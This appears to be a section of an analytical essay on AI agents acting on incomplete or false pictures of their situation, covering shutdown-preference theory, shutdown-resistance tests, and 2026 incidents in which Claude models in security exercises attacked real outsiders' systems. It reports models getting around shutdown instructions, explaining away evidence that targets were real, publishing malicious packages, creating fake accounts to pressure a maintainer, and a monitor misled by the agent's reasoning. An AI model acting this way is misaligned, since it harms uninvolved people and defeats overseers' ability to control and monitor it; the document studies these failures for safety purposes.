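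How fast the sum grows determines how long learning takes. If the sum grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of attempts, as in the last two rows, the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the reliability required. If the sum grows more slowly, the time needed can grow exponentially. For a single state, an agent can stop exploring once the sum reaches ln 80, or about 4.4, if its overall chance of failing must be at most 5 per cent. That takes about 120 attempts in the second row and 439 in the third.

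Engineers can sometimes tell whether an agent can find useful actions by random trial in a reasonable time. A helicopter's possible control settings, for example, can be divided into a finite list. Each random trial then has a constant chance of finding a useful setting, so the agent can learn to fly well reasonably quickly. When the chance is too low, Halpern and colleagues advise designers to program the useful actions into the agent.

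An agent exploring an unfamiliar problem has no such list, but the algorithm needs the discovery probabilities as an input. After 100 failures the agent could be in the first row, with little reason to go on, or in the third, with a good chance of success if it continues. It can't tell which from the failures alone, and it can't check a guess about the first row by waiting.

The algorithm also assumes that exploring is safe. Searching for a new action doesn't change the state, and once the agent finds an action, it learns what the action does by trying it many times. Until then, it assumes the action will yield the maximum possible reward. Alice's robot makes the opposite assumption about lava. Optimism makes sense in a video game, where a player can start again, but a robot that drives into lava to test it can't try again. Neither assumption suits every action, since some are more exposed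 to unknown results than others.

### Uncertainty, incomparable options and strict priorities

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) returns to the off-switch argument with an agent that learns from a record of a person's choices. The agent can carry out its plan, do nothing or let her decide. If she always chooses correctly and the agent is uncertain about her preferences, letting her decide is always best. If she sometimes makes mistakes and the agent has no uncertainty, letting her decide is never best. If she sometimes makes mistakes and the agent is uncertain, the best option depends on the case, so uncertainty is necessary for deferring to a fallible person but not sufficient.

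In each of 1,000 simulations, the agent saw 30 noisy choices. An agent that kept only its single best estimate of the person's preferences never deferred. Three others that calculated their uncertainty in different ways all deferred in some simulations, and the differences between them were small. Even a rough estimate of uncertainty is better than none if the agent uses it when choosing.

The second claim is that agents must allow for preferences that leave some options unranked. People who train language models often ask annotators which of two answers is better and don't let them decline to choose. Suppose an annotator values both privacy and convenience and can't compare two answers that trade one against the other. If she has to choose, she may pick the first on Monday and the second on Tuesday. An agent that assumes a single consistent ranking will treat one of these choices as a mistake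 and give her answers less weight. Benavoli and colleagues would let her say that she can't compare them. The agent can then represent her preferences with several utility functions and compare options by rules similar to maximality.

Their third claim concerns shutdown. Elliott Thornley had proved that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether someone presses their off button. A bonus of 100 for obeying a shutdown command might not outweigh this preference, because four unfinished tasks worth 30 each would be worth more than the bonus. An infinite bonus would make it impossible to compare tasks. Benavoli and colleagues instead rank options first by whether they obey the command, and consider the tasks only to break ties. This is called a lexicographic preference, because dictionaries order words in the same way.

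A strict priority is easy to apply only when it is clear whether an action violates it. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to fetch coffee by car, since any drive carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think a shutdown command avoids most of this difficulty. That may be true if someone has arranged for the system to stop safely, as when a pilot can take over from an autopilot. But if shutting down has a harmful consequence nobody has thought of, an agent that gives strict priority to shutdown commands will still obey.

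Benavoli and colleagues' model also assumes a complete list of states. The agent can be uncertain about which state is true and how the person values the outcomes, but the lists of states and outcomes are fixed from the start. They say that how to revise these lists in an open-ended world is an unsolved problem. Their argument therefore supports making an agent uncertain about how a person values the listed outcomes more than it supports any way of dealing with omitted ones.

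### Commitments that leave room for discoveries

Some agents have a reason to commit before they know all the possibilities. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness* considers the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver known to be committed to going straight can force the other to swerve. Piermont's Hal could pay to put off choosing a phone, but a driver who waits to commit loses this advantage.

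In the example, a driver called Alice faces a predictor who knows how she will respond to any move. If she always goes straight, the predictor swerves and she gets 0. If she would swerve when the predictor goes straight, it goes straight and she gets −1. If they crash, she gets −10. Alice goes straight if she is updateless, meaning that she chooses the policy that looks best from her initial standpoint and keeps to it even when later events make another action look better.

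Suppose she hasn't thought of a crazy driver who goes straight whatever she does, and the possibility occurs to her only when the other car fails to swerve. If she is closed-minded, she keeps to her plan and crashes. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability she should have given to crazy drivers at the beginning and follows the policy that would have been best then. If that probability is p, always going straight has an expected value of −10p, and being willing to swerve has a value of −1. She should therefore still go straight if p is 5 per cent, because −0.5 is better than −1, but swerve if p is 20 per cent, because −2 is worse.

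An opponent can exploit this if Alice would settle on a probability above 10 per cent. An ordinary predictor can go straight to make her think of crazy drivers. She then swerves and gets −1, where a closed-minded driver would have got 0 against the same opponent. Center on Long-Term Risk shows that no policy can always be both best from the beginning and safe from this kind of exploitation. It prefers a policy that is best from the beginning, because a driver who refuses to think about crazy drivers is poorly protected if she meets one.

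The harder problem is choosing p. The principle of indifference would give crazy drivers a probability of one half as soon as Alice thought of them, so an opponent could change her policy just by mentioning them. She needs a reason for her value of p that doesn't depend on who raised the possibility. Reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine p. Until someone finds a good way to set it, an open-minded agent will know to reconsider a commitment but not when to abandon it.

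### Tests on language models

The theorems concern idealised agents, and only experiments can show whether language models behave similarly. Schlatter and colleagues tested whether models would let someone shut them down. Benavoli and colleagues describe a simplified version in which the model has three tasks and learns during the first that starting the next will trigger a shutdown. Some models allowed the shutdown, but others, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes rewrote or got around the shutdown instruction to finish their work. Most were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though the system prompt normally takes priority over other instructions.

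These results fit the concern that an agent may put its task ahead of a command to stop. They aren't evidence about omitted outcomes, because the models had been told about the shutdown. Getting around an instruction the model has read is a different fault from overlooking a consequence nobody mentioned. The result about prompts is hard to explain as a simple calculation about finishing the task, since the task was the same in both versions. Newer models may behave differently.

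To test for menu dependence, experimenters can ask a model to choose between A and B many times, then add an option C that is worse than A in every respect and ask again. If the model chose A 50 per cent of the time before and 65 per cent afterwards, it has the weakness that Huber, Payne and Puto found in people. The experimenters have to shuffle the order of the options, or they may mistake a preference for the first item on a list for an effect of C. They also have to make sure that C carries no information, unlike the frog's legs in the restaurant example. A model that passes may still be unable to find a good option missing from the list, because the test only asks it to choose among options the experimenters wrote.

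Experiments that test whether an agent asks, pauses or proceeds when its instructions omit a serious consequence also need tasks whose omissions are harmless. Otherwise an agent that asks about everything would get a perfect score. Suppose one agent asks in 90 per cent of tasks of either kind, while another asks in 70 per cent of tasks with a serious omission and 10 per cent of the rest. If one task in twenty has a serious omission, only 5 per cent of the first agent's questions are about tasks with serious omissions, compared with 27 per cent of the second's. The first agent misses fewer serious omissions, but its overseer may stop reading its questions carefully.

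Such a test has the same limit as the fault-tree experiment, because whoever writes the task already knows what is missing. An agent might do well because its training data covered similar gaps, yet still proceed without asking when a task has a consequence that nobody has considered before.

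## AI agents that acted on a false picture of their surroundings

In 2026, AI agents in security tests attacked real computer systems that the testers hadn't known the agents could reach. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four such incidents involving the company's Claude language models. Each happened in a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and in seven runs they attacked outsiders' systems.

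The prompts didn't specify which systems were off limits. As is usual in such tests, Anthropic had also switched off the cyberattack safeguards that its released models have.

### Continuing or stopping

Let p be the probability that a target is real and has nothing to do with the exercise. Continuing brings a benefit b if the target belongs to the exercise and does harm h if it doesn't. If stopping is worth 0, continuing has the higher expected value only if:

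(1 − p) × b > p × h

| Probability that the target is real and unrelated | Continuing is better only if the harm is less than |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 times the benefit |
| 5% | 19 times the benefit |
| 25% | 3 times the benefit |
| 50% | the benefit |
| 90% | one ninth of the benefit |

A model that never considers that its target might be real acts as if the probability of that were zero, so it continues however great the harm would be. Yet even a small chance that the target is real can be reason enough to stop. Capturing a flag in a test gives the testers a little information about the model's abilities. If breaking into a company's database is a hundred times as bad as getting that information is good, the model should stop when there is a 1 per cent chance that the database is real.

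### What each model left out or explained away

Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its assigned target, then came across a real company with almost the same name. In four runs it attacked the company's systems, and in the most aggressive of these it downloaded user records and deleted an account. Its reasoning described the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise. It did not estimate the probability that this was a real company unconnected to the test until Anthropic later asked what the system was, and its answers then averaged 25 per cent. At that probability, it should have stopped unless the harm was less than three times the benefit.

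Anthropic also restarted the model partway through the record of the incident, sometimes after editing the evidence. In these replays, Opus 4.7 acted against the company 69 per cent of the time with no edits, and 67 per cent with a registration record showing that the business was years old, which the model already knew. A notice refusing access reduced the figure to 23 per cent, and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. An agent should change its behaviour in this way when it receives information that was missing from its picture of the situation.

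An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but another misconfiguration made the command fail, and it tried seven more times during the run. It also broke into an outsider's machine and read someone's personal information. It raised the possibility that it was attacking an unrelated party in only 1 per cent of its reasoning passages. The model had preferred stopping to continuing at least once, and although the command didn't work, it could still have done nothing until its budget ran out.

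An internal research model lost its target when the test shut that machine down after 24 hours. The model ran experiments to test whether the internet it had reached was real, concluded that it was a sealed replica, and broke into a neighbouring system. Separate copies of the model, shown each of its observations in isolation, judged 66 per cent of them to be signs of a real system, compared with only 31 per cent for the model during the incident. When Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model end a broken task without penalty, the model gave up within four turns in every replay that began when the target disappeared.

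Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that worries Anthropic most. It planned to publish a malicious package in a public software repository, hoping that its fictional target would install it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the model recognised early on that publishing it on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". The model then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026, which was correct. It published the package, fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

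Mythos 5 had therefore listed both the possibility and the harm. Separate copies of the model judged 79 per cent of the incoming evidence to be real, but the model itself clearly labelled it as real at only 1 per cent of its steps. In one replay it put the probability that its target was real at 5 per cent, then lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent when asked why it was going ahead. That change raised the harm it could accept from 19 times the benefit to between 49 and 99 times, and an agent that adjusts its probabilities to suit its choice can justify almost any action. In 56 per cent of exchanges where it was questioned like this, the model withdrew its admission that the harm was possible, and in only 7 per cent did it stop or scale back.

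### How the overseers' checks failed too

Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the exercises knew that the connection was open. The models had the same false picture of the test, which they had got partly from the prompt. The overseers, who were supposed to catch the models' mistakes, had therefore helped cause this one.

The same belief also weakened the other protections. If the agents could not reach real systems, there was little reason to list forbidden systems, keep the cyber safeguards on or watch the runs as they happened. Each decision made sense in a sealed environment, but they all failed together when the environment turned out to be open. Ord and colleagues' point about safety arguments that share an assumption also applies to safeguards. By the time of its July report, Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations affected in the first three incidents,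 and neither had noticed the intrusion.

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can also adopt the agent's false picture. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, itself a language model, on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because the agent's repeated statements that everything was simulated led it to rate the rest as harmless. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 per cent. The reverse happened with the internal research model. The monitor caught that incident only because the model had written about the harm it was doing, and it flagged nothing when it saw the actions alone. An overseer would do better to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning.

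In July, Anthropic's investigators reported that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, mainly because the models kept describing their targets as simulated. In September the company withdrew that judgement and said it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model wrote.

### A harm the model could name

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept the change. The attempt failed and caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned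 actions in nine of the model's 43 runs.

These testers had deliberately given the agents internet access. The check that caught the agents also didn't depend on anything they wrote. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems and contained the incident within about an hour. But the check worked late, since a passage from the institute's technical report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, dates the activity from 25 to 28 July.

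In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. They took the summary of earlier work that the model relied on and added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The model then continued with simulated tools, so nobody was at risk. With about four clarifications, the model more often than not answered, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16.

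A missing fact alone does not seem to explain Mythos 5's conduct, because the model could state that fact and still acted as before. Opus 4.7, by contrast, changed its conduct once it had the fact it was missing. By the table above, an agent that continues when it puts the probability that the target is real at 90 per cent must count the harm as less than a ninth of the benefit. So one explanation is that Mythos 5 gave harm to outsiders very little weight compared with finishing its task.

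Another possibility is that the agent didn't weigh the harm at all while it was working. Across the models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested, only 11 to 57 per cent of attacking runs contained any reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A model may know a fact when asked about it but fail to use it in the middle of a long task. In an experiment that supports this, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, and stopped in 40 per cent when the reminder came three turns earlier.

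A third possibility is that the model didn't believe the clarifications. It sometimes remarked that its summary contradicted itself, and its reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting the conclusion that would let the attack go on. Honest mistakes should sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion. The researchers suggest that training may have rewarded reasoning that lets a task be completed, but they had no access to the training records.

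The two investigations reached different results on how much plain facts can help. In Anthropic's replays, technical signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 said it was real from about 11 to 88 per cent at one point, but did not clearly change what it did. A blunt statement that the server was live and not a replica always stopped it from publishing the package by its original route, though in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it. Anthropic placed that statement in the latest output the model read, while AISI's clarifications were part of a long summary, so the difference may come more from timing than from content.

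In AISI's test, a direct order had more effect than information. When the summary also told the model not to attack, the model continued attacking in only 3 of 25 replays. Such orders are weak protection, because an overseer can forbid only the harms she has thought of. An agent that responds to harm itself can sometimes avoid those she missed.

Better instructions and clarifying questions help when an agent lacks a fact. If the agent has the fact and proceeds anyway, the overseer has to change its training or limit what it can do.

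### Changes since the incidents

Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it found signs of internet access. By September it had monitors that halt a run when a model probes the boundary of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. By then it had also set security requirements for outside partners. It also added tests with no solution inside the permitted scope, which it had never tried before. UK AISI has tightened its security and monitoring, and no longer provides internet access by default in its cyber tests.

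The new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in the recorded incidents. This is good evidence that they would stop a repeat, but weaker evidence that they would stop a failure that looks different, because Anthropic built them with these incidents in mind.

Newer models also behave better in simulated versions of the incidents.

| Model | Took a severely harmful action in Anthropic's test | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in Järviniemi and colleagues' test |
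|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 did by far the worst on both tests, but the tests give widely different rates of misbehaviour for the newer models. They count different actions, and Anthropic's test is designed to provoke bad conduct. Lessons from the incidents can't explain the improvement, because Anthropic wasn't closely tracking this kind of biased reasoning until it investigated them. Part of the improvement may come from models behaving well because they suspect they are in an alignment test, rather than from better alignment. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2 per cent of AISI's simulated runs, whereas the later Claude models did so much more often.

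A training experiment gives more direct evidence. Anthropic copied a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained the copy with more exercises designed to teach limits, such as impossible tasks that reward only accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the midway version averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1 and the copy about 2.8. The released model and the copy both started from the midway version, so the extra exercises probably account for much of the difference between them. However, the comparison used only 12 simulated scenarios, and another model did the scoring.

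Anthropic had left early versions of these exercises out of the released model's training. It had trained one version with them and one without, and its employees found the one without much more usable. That version's training also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Its alignment scores were slightly worse, but within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs. Anthropic now thinks removing the exercises was a mistake. It made that decision when its tests barely detected the harm and its staff could see the benefit every day.

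### What a few incidents can establish

A single incident shows that a model can attack outsiders while describing them as simulated, and that its overseers can also fail to notice the targets are real. Estimating how often this happens takes more data. Anthropic's first review found six affected runs among 141,006, or about 4 in 100,000, while Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21 per cent of its runs at AISI. The two figures cover different models and tasks, and Anthropic's doesn't separate runs in which the model had lost its target and found an open connection from runs in which everything worked.

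Replays provide many more observations, but they all start from the same few histories, so a peculiarity of one case can recur in many of them, as it could in the judgments of the seven engineers who assessed one embankment. Replays also can't establish how models behave in ordinary work. Anthropic considers such conduct unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack, but in its simulated software and data engineering tasks, which involved no hacking exercise, Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary of its environment about 60 per cent of the time.

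Comparisons between single incidents are even less reliable. In July, Anthropic noted that only the most recent of the three models had stopped once it recognised that its target was real. This made the company cautiously optimistic that more advanced models might respond better. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the same model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of runs.
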